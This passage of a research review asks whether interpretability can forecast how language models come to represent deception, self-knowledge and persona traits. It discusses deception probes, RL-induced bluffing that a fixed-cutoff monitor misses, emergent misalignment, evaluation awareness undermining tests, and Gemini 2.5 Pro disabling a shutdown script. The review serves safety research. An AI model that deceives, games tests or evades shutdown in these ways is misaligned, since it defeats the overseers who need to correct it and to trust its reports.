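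Many test scenarios may also amount to fiction, in which a false statement is like an actor's line and isn't meant to fool anyone. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions describing its rigid posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked it what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often answered "AI safety researcher".

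A prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to get it to stop claiming this. If Gemini had come to believe the claim, it was mistaken rather than lying. So a model's answers contradicting each other across conversations doesn't prove deception.

Bad labels can make the worse of two detectors look better. Suppose a dataset has 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, of which 90 are role-play and 10 involve a real attempt to mislead. A detector that responds only to role-play would flag 90, and a perfect detector of deceptive intent would flag 10. A forecaster who correctly predicted when a representation of role-play would form could also get credit for predicting deception.

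Researchers could label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning contains a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models. However, every positive example would then contain a written plan, so a detector trained on these labels could learn to recognise the written plan and miss deception that occurs without one.

A language model may have no single representation of deception. A chess program can often play a particular kind of attack without any internal component that represents it, because a general search produces each move. If deception in language models works like this, a forecast that a deception feature will form would be wrong, even for a model that regularly deceives people.

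### Models trained to deceive

Researchers can train a model to deceive so that they know in advance when it will do so. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to answer ordinary maths problems correctly and problems with a harmful theme incorrectly, without any instruction to lie. Some of the example answers originally cited such an instruction, so the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite the reasoning to sound as if the model had decided to deceive by itself.

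These labels are useful for checking whether a probe depends on an instruction in the prompt. But the training rewards the model for producing certain text, whatever its reason for doing so. It may have learned to give wrong answers when the theme is harmful, much like the model that gives them to anyone called Alice. The rewritten reasoning doesn't settle this, because the model learned to produce that text too.

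Researchers can also give a model a known belief by training it on invented documents, as Donnelly and colleagues did with their X100 models, and then train it to deny that belief. Smith and colleagues were initially optimistic about this approach, but they now think that researchers would still have to establish that the model holds the belief, and that training it to hide the belief makes this harder. Even if researchers succeeded, they couldn't use the model to learn when deception arises in ordinary training, because they decided when to introduce it.

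### Forecasting when a model will learn to bluff

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by forecasting false claims instead of intentions. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) examines when reinforcement learning will teach a model to claim things it can't support. In one task, a model judges whether a short program is correct. If it answers "correct", it receives a reward *b* without any check. If it answers "buggy", it receives a reward *r* only if it also supplies an input on which the program fails.

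On a buggy program, the false answer always earns *b*. The honest answer earns *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding a failing input. Honesty therefore pays better on average when

*pr/b* > 1

If *p* is 0.66, *r* has to be more than 1.52 times *b*. Developers can measure *p* before reinforcement learning starts, so they can forecast this threshold.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, using models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. No run above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing. A few runs slightly below it stayed honest, because practice raised the model's success rate before bluffing became dominant. But developers can't simply set *r* very high, because at *pr/b* = 3 both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

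They also recorded a forecast before running one set of experiments. At *pr/b* = 0.92, their more detailed model gave each of three runs a 4 to 13% chance of returning to honesty within 160 steps, and none did. The simple threshold would have predicted the same result, so this test hardly distinguishes the two.

In another version of the task, the model judged whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe for the right answer before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff. Its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, so the models continued to represent which conclusions follow, even though their answers no longer reflected this. But the activations had shifted, so with its original cutoff the probe gave the wrong verdict on 55 to 98% of the cases where the conclusion doesn't follow. A monitor with a fixed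 cutoff would have missed many of the bluffs.

These bluffs are false claims that earn a reward, and the experiment does not show that the models aim to mislead anyone. The forecast also concerns only behaviour, but it is still one of the few cases where researchers predicted a safety-relevant change from measurements made before the training that caused it.

### Lying as a topic and lying as a policy

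A base model probably represents lying long before it represents any deception of its own. Human text contains many lies, and a model predicts the text better if it tracks them. If a thief in a novel tells the police that he was at home, predicting the rest of the scene requires keeping track of where he was and what the police believe. This usefulness for prediction is a reason to expect representations of what lying means and of other people's lies, but not of the model's own intent to mislead.

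A base model continues text in the voice it was written in, including the voices of liars. Post-training makes the assistant's voice the usual one. If the assistant then learns to deceive users, it might reuse the features that represent lying characters, or it might learn to deceive in a way that barely involves them. In the second case, a probe trained on stories about fraud could work in the base model but fail to detect the assistant's deception.

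Researchers could remove a candidate direction to test whether it represents lying as a topic or whether the assistant's own policy depends on it. If it represents lying as a topic, removing it should make the model worse at spotting lies in a story. If the assistant's policy depends on it, removing it should also change how often the assistant misleads people without being told to. In that case, the direction should also be more active when the assistant says something false to a user who would believe it than when it makes the same statement as an obvious joke.

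No published study appears to have measured when a representation of deception forms, even in the weaker sense of lying as a topic. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applied probes for other properties to 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B, and to 20 from the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Researchers could use the same checkpoints, with labelled stories about honest and dishonest characters, to find out when a model starts to represent other people's lies. To find out when the model's own deceptive policy forms, they would need to repeat the removal experiment through post-training, with examples of deception that they can label confidently.

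## When does a model form a representation of itself, and can fine-tuning data predict how it changes?

People use "self-model" to mean at least three things. One is a model's representation of the assistant, the character that developers train it to play. Another is information about its own learned behaviour, such as a habit of flattering users. A third is the ability to report on its current activations. These seem to arise at different times. Directions for character traits form in the first 1% of pretraining, but so far researchers have only seen post-trained models detect changes in their own activations.

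### The assistant as one character among many

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined how the assistant relates to the other characters a model can play. They had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters take on 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. For every role, they averaged the middle-layer activations using only the answers in which the model adopted the role. They also recorded answers the models gave as themselves.

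The roles varied most along a direction from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The default assistant was at the professional extreme, but well inside the roles' range on the next nine directions. The roles' positions along the main direction correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the assistant's average activations minus the average over all the roles. Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim another identity, sometimes with an invented birthplace and career.

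Lu and colleagues used two tests to find out how much of this exists before post-training. In the first, they fed the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that the post-trained version had written, and the main directions were nearly identical in the two models. So the base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them, although the text already contained the assistant's style. In the second, they added the axis from post-trained models to the activations of two base models and had these complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters and later acquires associations such as being an AI.

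Neither test shows that a base model has a representation of itself. Its completion of "I would describe myself as" describes whoever might have written those words. In Berglund and colleagues' terms, the knowledge isn't yet self-locating.

The layers in which the assistant appears depend on the prompt. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that evoke the assistant. It reports that at layer 9 these features were active in every setting, including stories. By layers 17 and 22 they had disappeared from stories, but the assistant's traits were still present when the model played a role in a conversation.

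### Traits in the first fraction of pretraining

In 2025, Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for traits such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One extracts them in four steps:

1. Write one instruction that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both instructions. A second model scores the answers, and only coherent ones that show the intended behaviour are kept for the next step.
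3. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers in each group.
4. Subtract the average for the suppressed trait from the average for the expressed trait.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) traced persona vectors across 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex as either cruel or harmless and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet.

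Usable vectors existed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method fails until the model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector hardly worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this order to how common and simple each trait is in the training text. That fits the quantization model, but four traits are too few to test it.

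Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the post-trained model, but the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining. A developer who identifies a trait early may therefore need to extract its direction again later. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that vectors for the evil trait from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its post-trained version.

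These vectors came from stories about Alex, yet steering with them changed how the assistant behaved. This suggests that the assistant and fictional characters share some directions, which was an open question in the case of lying. However, steering alone can't show that the assistant normally uses these directions.

### Knowledge of one's own behaviour

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) reported behavioural self-awareness, a model's ability to describe behaviour it has learned.

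*Looking Inward* (2024) tested for this kind of knowledge by training a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and training other models on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the others did. When the researchers then changed its behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is evidence that the model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks, but Song and colleagues' result on sampling temperature shows that this information doesn't cover everything about the model.

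When fine-tuning gives a model a new behaviour, the model can't know about that behaviour any earlier. Models also seem to need post-training to recognise their own text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can tell when they are generating a text themselves and base models can't. Earlier studies it cites found the same difference when models had to pick out their own writing afterwards. The paper interprets this ability as recognition of the assistant, which is plausible because a base model has no style of its own to recognise.

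### Noticing a change in one's own activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate and must depend causally on that state. That causal influence must be internal, so that the model isn't inferring the state from what it has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, not merely put the state into words. Lindsey doesn't claim to have demonstrated this last condition directly.

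To test the others, Lindsey inserted known concepts into the activations of Claude models. For example, he subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for one in capital letters, then added the difference while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did, and linked the thought to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified the concept about 20% of the time. The other models did worse, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

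*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies when the ability appears. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. The post-trained version made no false claims and detected some of the real injections. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the change came during DPO, the training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers then ran short training experiments to find out why. The figures below are the correct detection rate minus the false detection rate, in percentage points.

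| Model | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Released checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| The same, with more fine-tuning on the better answers | −13.5 |
| The same, with DPO | +14.4 |
| The same, with DPO on shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| The same, with DPO on reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| Base model with DPO only | +8.4 |
| Released checkpoint after DPO | +9.8 |

The subject of the answers made little difference. Training on any single kind of data gave some ability to detect injections, and removing any one kind didn't eliminate it. It would have been hard to guess from such data that the model would learn to report on its activations, but a developer could now predict this effect for the next model trained with DPO.

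In the post-trained Gemma, one group of features makes "no" the default answer. Another group responds to unusual activations and suppresses the first, so the model can say "yes". This mechanism is less like human introspection than the word "introspection" suggests. The base model lacks this circuit. When the researchers removed the refusal direction, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model may therefore detect much more than it reports, so forecasters have to specify whether they are predicting the circuit or the answers.

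The circuit's critical components lie about 70% of the way through Gemma, and Lindsey's models were most sensitive about two thirds of the way through. These figures are less informative than they look because the Gemma experiments injected the concept at layer 37 of 62, so only later layers could have detected it.

### Forecasting the effect of a fine-tuning dataset

Because trait directions exist before fine-tuning, a developer can use them to predict what a dataset will do. Chen and others proposed persona vectors partly for this kind of screening. Suppose that the dataset consists of prompts with example answers. The developer runs each example answer through the model, averages the activations *h* over its tokens, and projects the result onto the persona vector *v*. A high value might only reflect the topic of the prompt. The developer therefore also projects the answer that the model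 itself would have given and takes the difference:

projection difference = average of (*h* for the example answer − *h* for the model's own answer) · *v*/‖*v*‖

If the example answers average 3.1 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 1.9 (both numbers are invented), the difference is 1.2, so fine-tuning should make the model more sycophantic. To convert 1.2 into a rate of sycophantic answers, the developer would need results from earlier fine-tuning runs.

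One study gives some reason to expect such forecasts to work. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measured how 48 fine-tuning runs moved models along seven trait directions. A single combination of the traits accounted for most of the variation between runs, and it barely changed when the researchers left out any one of the four datasets. If most harmful datasets move a model in the same direction, a forecaster mainly has to predict how far the model will move.

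A related method has produced figures that one can compare with a baseline. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged the last-token activations over a fine-tuning dataset, added a multiple of this average to the original model's activations, and asked it test questions. Some of their datasets looked harmless but were designed to give a model a particular preference, an effect called subliminal learning. For Qwen3-14B, the share of answers that named the target was as follows:

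| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The method predicted the right direction in three cases and was close in two, but its average error was 40 percentage points. Predicting no change would have given an average error of 46 points. On four datasets that affected how often the model gave unsafe answers, the average errors were 4.0 points for the method and 4.2 for predicting no change. This small advantage may not be real, because the researchers tried a range of injection strengths and used the best result as the prediction.

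The New York case also shows that a model fine-tuned on neutral data would be a better baseline. Neutral fine-tuning cut that preference to 0.8%, so the fall came from fine-tuning in general. Relative to the neutral run, the New York data raised the preference slightly, as Wang, Xu and colleagues had intended. Still, the method took only about 450 seconds of computing time on this model, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for the fine-tuning, and could identify the rise for Reagan from four examples.

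### A side effect that came as a surprise

Also in 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to prompts unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) explain that this was surprising because the concepts that describe the training task, such as insecure code, are different from those that describe the result, such as being generally evil. A developer who screened the data for its effect on code quality would have missed the main problem. Projecting the data onto an evil vector might have caught it, but the developer would have needed a reason to test for that trait.

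The researchers got the same effect from wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after the harmful fine-tuning, then steered with each of the top 1,000. They named the most influential one the toxic persona because it is active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other influential features relate to sarcasm.

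Their explanation is that the model learned many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice lowers the loss by making the characters who would give such advice more active, and these characters also behave badly in other situations. Later work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely tied to these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that even stories about human characters can pass those characters' traits on to the assistant.

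The toxic persona feature can also serve as an early warning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixes of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for insecure code, but the feature was already clearly more active at 5%. However, they had found the feature by studying models they knew to be misaligned. In a fairer check, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. An auditor who read that list might have become suspicious without knowing what to look for, though only after the model had been fine-tuned.

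Predicting emergent misalignment for every dataset of bad examples would also produce many false alarms. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and stopping the fine-tuning early usually prevented it. Smaller effects may be more common, and the result depends on how misalignment is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models that have the same misalignment rate on a standard set of questions but misbehave in different ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial properties of the data. When they trained misaligned models on good examples, the models seemed to recover quickly, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length.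 Sudden changes in the weights that fine-tuning added also didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

Fine-tuning data can help forecast how a model will change because fine-tuning often strengthens or weakens something that pretraining already produced. These forecasts can't predict a new concept, because a persona vector measures movement only along the direction researchers chose to extract, and an autoencoder trained before fine-tuning has no feature for something that fine-tuning creates. For example, the circuit that detects injected thoughts didn't exist in the base model, so projecting the DPO data onto known trait directions would not have predicted it.

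### Does text about AI shape the assistant?

If the assistant draws on characters from its pretraining data, stories about AI systems may affect the character it takes on. In 2025, Alex Turner called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model trained on text that describes AI systems as treacherous learns that it is an AI system and acts treacherously. This would be a harmful case of the out-of-context reasoning that Berglund and colleagues studied.

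Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether pretraining text about AI affects how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents about AI or hostile non-human intelligences, about 9% of the total. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice. The systems behave well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. They had written the invented documents to match only one of two groups of scenarios.

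| Training text | Bad choices, matched scenarios | Bad choices, separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With extra badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With extra well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Each scenario has two options, so a model that guessed would choose the bad one half the time. The ordinary model's 45% is therefore weak evidence that it is inclined to misbehave, and adding stories of bad behaviour only raised this rate to about 50%. Adding stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to scenarios the stories didn't cover.

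All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also chose badly less often than the ordinary one, the opposite of the expected effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with more exposure to bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. On the matched scenarios, the self-fulfilling hypothesis therefore predicted the direction of every effect correctly before post-training, but got one wrong afterwards.

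Each condition had only one training run, because a run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor. The scenarios also measure the models' choices, not their representations. The researchers have released the models, so others could extract an assistant axis from each and check whether the extra documents changed the character or only its answers to this kind of question. The extra stories of good behaviour did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, which suggests that the change may be limited.

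## Should research aim to forecast representations or to inspect trained models better?

Tice and colleagues trained four models and compared them to learn how stories about AI affect a model. A good enough theory would have let them calculate the effect before training. Researchers disagree about whether to work towards such a theory or to develop better ways to inspect trained models. Much of the research on training falls between the two, because it inspects saved checkpoints without predicting what later ones will contain.

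### The case for forecasting

Pretraining a large model is expensive to repeat, so a developer who finds an unwanted representation at the end has few good options. If they had expected it, they could have changed the data, known where to look, and run the most important behavioural tests before the model could recognise them. Once the model can recognise tests, good behaviour in them is weaker evidence. A forecast made from the training data avoids this problem because it is made before the model exists.

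Simon and colleagues hope for a theory they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics, and compare mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks, to biology. They want learning mechanics to provide predictive tools for designing datasets and a rigorous foundation for safety work. They also think it would help regulators, who can't easily regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly.

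One part of the theory already saves developers money. The best learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) normally changes with a network's width, so developers would have to search for it again at every size. Theorists found a way to scale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. This method forecasts a good learning rate but not what the network will represent.

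In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland, a founder of the research nonprofit Timaeus, argues from the history of steam engines that AI now needs an equivalent of thermodynamics. Engineers were improving steam engines by trial and error when a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich in 1817, killing ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and there were calls for research into the underlying laws. By Hoogland's account, thermodynamics followed within two to five decades. He compares today's guardrails to safety valves and tests for dangerous capabilities to pressure tests.

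The same history supports inspection, because engineers could use valves and pressure tests decades before they had the theory. Hoogland argues more persuasively that testing is limited, because two models can behave identically in training but differently after release. A developer therefore needs to know which internal structure the data produced.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the free-energy formula to describe a case where the training data correctly specify the intended behaviour, but this behaviour requires a complex solution and a simpler, misaligned one fits the data nearly as well. A Bayesian learner with too little data would favour the misaligned solution. A developer who could calculate the loss and complexity of both solutions would know how much more data to collect, but nobody can yet do this for a large model.

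### Explaining a mechanism by its history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, gives a different reason to look beyond the finished model. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she criticises researchers who explain a network's structure without asking how it arose. She compares them to Europeans who once thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being a good host. When biologists considered how cuckoos evolved, they could see that the bird had been tricked.

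Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) describes neurons in an image classifier that respond only to one class, such as cats. The network performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, so finding them in a trained model doesn't show that the network needs them. They may be left over from an early stage of development, like the human tailbone.

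Ablation can also mislead, because removing a neuron may damage a skill the neuron doesn't perform if other parts of the network interact with it. Saphra thinks the link between a structure and a skill is more convincing when the two arise together. In one model trained to fill in missing words, a structure formed just before the model improved quickly on difficult grammar. Comparing many training runs from different random starts gives even stronger evidence.

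This is a good argument for studying training, but not necessarily for forecasting. Saphra proposes repeating each analysis at several checkpoints, which means more inspection. She also accepts that some claims don't need a training history, such as that a model's activations contain certain information. Her argument matters most for determining whether behaviour depends on a representation.

She cites one result that comes close to a forecast. Lovering and others found that they could learn more about a fine-tuned model from how easily a feature could be extracted before fine-tuning, together with an analysis of the fine-tuning data, than from a probe at the end. Outside researchers can rarely attempt this on the largest models, because companies seldom release intermediate checkpoints and almost never release a second training run.

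### The case for inspection

Inspection examines the model that people will use, including the effects of any mistakes in its training. The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, a podcast episode with Hoogland and his co-founder Daniel Murfet, describes one such mistake. While training Claude 4, Anthropic accidentally left out a safety dataset about harmful system prompts, and the model learned to follow those prompts instead of refusing them. Anthropic discovered this through behavioural tests. A forecast based on the training plan would have assumed the dataset was included.

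Inspection also doesn't need a theory of the training data. Forecasters depend on inspection, because they have to examine the trained model to check their predictions.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. They now start from a safety problem and choose a proxy task, a measurable version of it that they can study in current models. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or fitting a probe. They want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value results in the next two to five. They are sceptical of long-term research that has no milestones.

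This view comes partly from the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which they worked on for much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but later concluded that they had learned little from this measure. They had expected a probe built from sparse features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, but it mostly did not.

Sometimes researchers didn't need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

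Google DeepMind's team takes its main example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing directions related to evaluation awareness led to more misaligned actions. The team presents this as using interpretability to repair a broken test. They say the model was recognising tests and deliberately choosing the most ethical action. This goes further than Anthropic, which concluded that test recognition was only part of the explanation. The DeepMind team acknowledges that a steering direction might contain concepts related to misalignment, but doubts that it did here.

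The team recommends waiting to study problems that current models barely exhibit. They think it would be hard, for example, to study deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, because nobody knows what those models will look like. Forecasters could reply that waiting is risky. People had discussed evaluation awareness for years before researchers saw much of it in 2025, and it then undermined Anthropic's existing tests.

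### How much understanding is enough?

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within a week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. He was speaking for himself, not his team. He compares simple experiments on a model to debugging a program by printing a few values, which is slow and can mislead, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes mistaken assumptions. Gao expects the difference to matter most when several explanations fit a model's behaviour, as they may when it is scheming.

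Gao's other reason is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones. A safety method is more likely to keep working if developers know why it works, and they may notice when it is about to fail. This is also a good argument for forecasts, although Gao doesn't use it that way. An explanation of why training produces a representation might apply to the next model too, while a probe direction is specific to one model.

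Gao also denies that ambitious research lacks milestones. Researchers can check whether a proposed circuit explains a behaviour by disabling everything outside the circuit. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in models trained to be easier to interpret. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of.

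One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible, because showing that nothing else in the network affects an answer would require knowing every detail. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that simpler methods find a warning signal and then select against it, which favors models that hide it. Forecasting wouldn't completely avoid this problem. If developers kept changing the training data until a probe found nothing, they might select data that produce a representation the probe can't read.

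Murfet likes sparse autoencoders but is concerned that no theory connects the structures they reveal to the training process, so a developer can't know whether a finding will survive further training. Murfet says Chris Olah of Anthropic answered that fine-tuning probably reuses existing representations and circuits. The evidence is mixed, since Llama's truth direction survived post-training but its refusal direction transferred poorly. Developers therefore have to inspect again after further training, which is usually easier than predicting which findings will last.

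Even supporters of inspection see limits to it. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging research by its results on practical tasks crowds out work that would improve understanding. A developer who chooses inspection over forecasting shouldn't expect certainty from it.

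### Can a theory deal with meaning?

Simon and colleagues concede that "semantically-meaningful functions resist mathematical characterization". Nobody can write a formula that uses pixels to distinguish dogs from cats, and the difference between a test and an ordinary request is no easier to formalise. Learning mechanics mainly describes averages over a whole network, and its advocates expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from interpretability.

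The work on months and stars partly avoids this problem. Karkada and colleagues needed only a list of twelve words and counts of how often they co-occur with other words, not a formula for "month". A forecaster applying the same idea to evaluation awareness would need a labelled collection of tests and ordinary requests, as a probe does. Reliable labels don't exist for strategic deception, so neither forecasting nor probing can make much progress on it.

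Inspection has the advantage over forecasting once labeled examples exist. Researchers can train a probe on a few hundred of them without describing the rest of the training data. To forecast the representation, they would also need a theory of how the concept relates to everything else the model learns from, and of which of several possible solutions training will find.

### A decade of theory and new models every few months

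Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve in the next decade. At least three matter for forecasting safety-relevant representations: how to describe the structure of natural data, how to define a feature formally, and when models trained differently learn similar representations. Forecasts based on small models depend on the third. Research so far suggests that different networks often do learn similar representations, but the result depends heavily on the similarity measure.

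Companies release new models every few months, and a new model can be much better than the last at recognising when it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 was. A theory that takes ten years to develop won't help anyone decide how to test the next few models.

Simon and colleagues reply that major sciences usually take several decades to develop, and that parts of a theory can be useful long before it is finished, as the learning-rate result shows. In response to the suggestion that AI systems will soon solve these problems by themselves, they say they think people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI, unless people are willing to let AI systems police themselves. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that a difficult project can still be necessary, although this doesn't address the risk that the theory will arrive too late.

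A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to judging research by its expected payoff at all, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world and that a ten-year limit might have discouraged them. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already prefer to do so.

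That may be true of interpretability as a whole, but few people work on forecasting. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers study how structures form during training, and most of their work is detection. Wiblin puts the number working on mechanistic interpretability in the hundreds. A few researchers could therefore move to forecasting without much loss to inspection, although forecasting isn't necessarily promising just because few people work on it.

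### When a correct forecast changes nothing

Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. The precaution is worthwhile on average if

*p* > *C*/*L*

A forecast matters only if it moves *p*, the probability that the concept forms, across *C*/*L*, the cost of a monitor divided by the harm it would prevent. If that ratio is one fifth, a developer should install the monitor whenever *p* is above 20%. For a concept that forms in 90% of comparable models, the developer would install it anyway. A theory that raises the estimate to 97% may be right, and may even have a better Brier score than the base rate, but it doesn't change the decision.

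Most forecasts that a representation will form have this problem, because models learn nearly any concept that is common in text and useful for prediction. It would be more useful, but much harder, to forecast that a common concept will *not* form, or that a model will start to act on a concept it already represents.

Forecasters and inspectors can also miss a concept that nobody has thought of. A probe finds only what its designer labelled, and a forecast covers only the concepts chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders give inspectors an advantage because they can reveal concepts nobody was looking for. Researchers studying why models invent facts, for example, unexpectedly found features that seem to indicate whether the model knows anything about a particular person or thing. Nanda's team still values autoencoders for this kind of discovery, though it has been disappointed with them for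 other uses.

A theory can also occasionally predict structure that earlier researchers had not reported. For example, Storan and colleagues predicted additional harmonics in the representation of stars, but they already knew that the points were stars. If a theory predicted an unfamiliar pattern in a model's activations, someone would still have to inspect the trained model to find out what the pattern meant.

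### Filtering the training data

The case for forecasting is strongest for choosing pretraining data, because a developer has to choose most of it before there is a model to inspect. To decide whether to remove some documents, the developer needs to predict how a model trained with them would differ from one trained without them. Predicting that a model trained with the documents will have the representation isn't enough, because a model trained without them might learn it from the remaining text.

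Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points on one group of scenarios and 18 on the other. A forecast with a typical error of 20 points could not have distinguished these effects from no effect. The closest existing method, which Wang, Xu and colleagues used to predict how fine-tuning would change a model's preferences, had an average error of 40 points.

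For now, the main alternative is to train small models with and without the documents and inspect both. Developers can also postpone deciding whether to add documents. Tice and colleagues got nearly the full benefit from stories about well-behaved AI by adding them in the last 1% of pretraining, so a developer could inspect a late checkpoint first. This doesn't work for removing text, since the model has already learned from it.

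Fine-tuning data is different because developers can run the fine-tuning and inspect the result. At the speeds Wang, Xu and colleagues reported, forecasting the effects of 100 candidate datasets would take about 12 hours of computing, compared with 47 to 69 hours to fine-tune on all of them. Developers could still use a fairly inaccurate forecast to choose which ten datasets to fine-tune on first, if it ranks the dangerous ones near the top.

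### Placing probes

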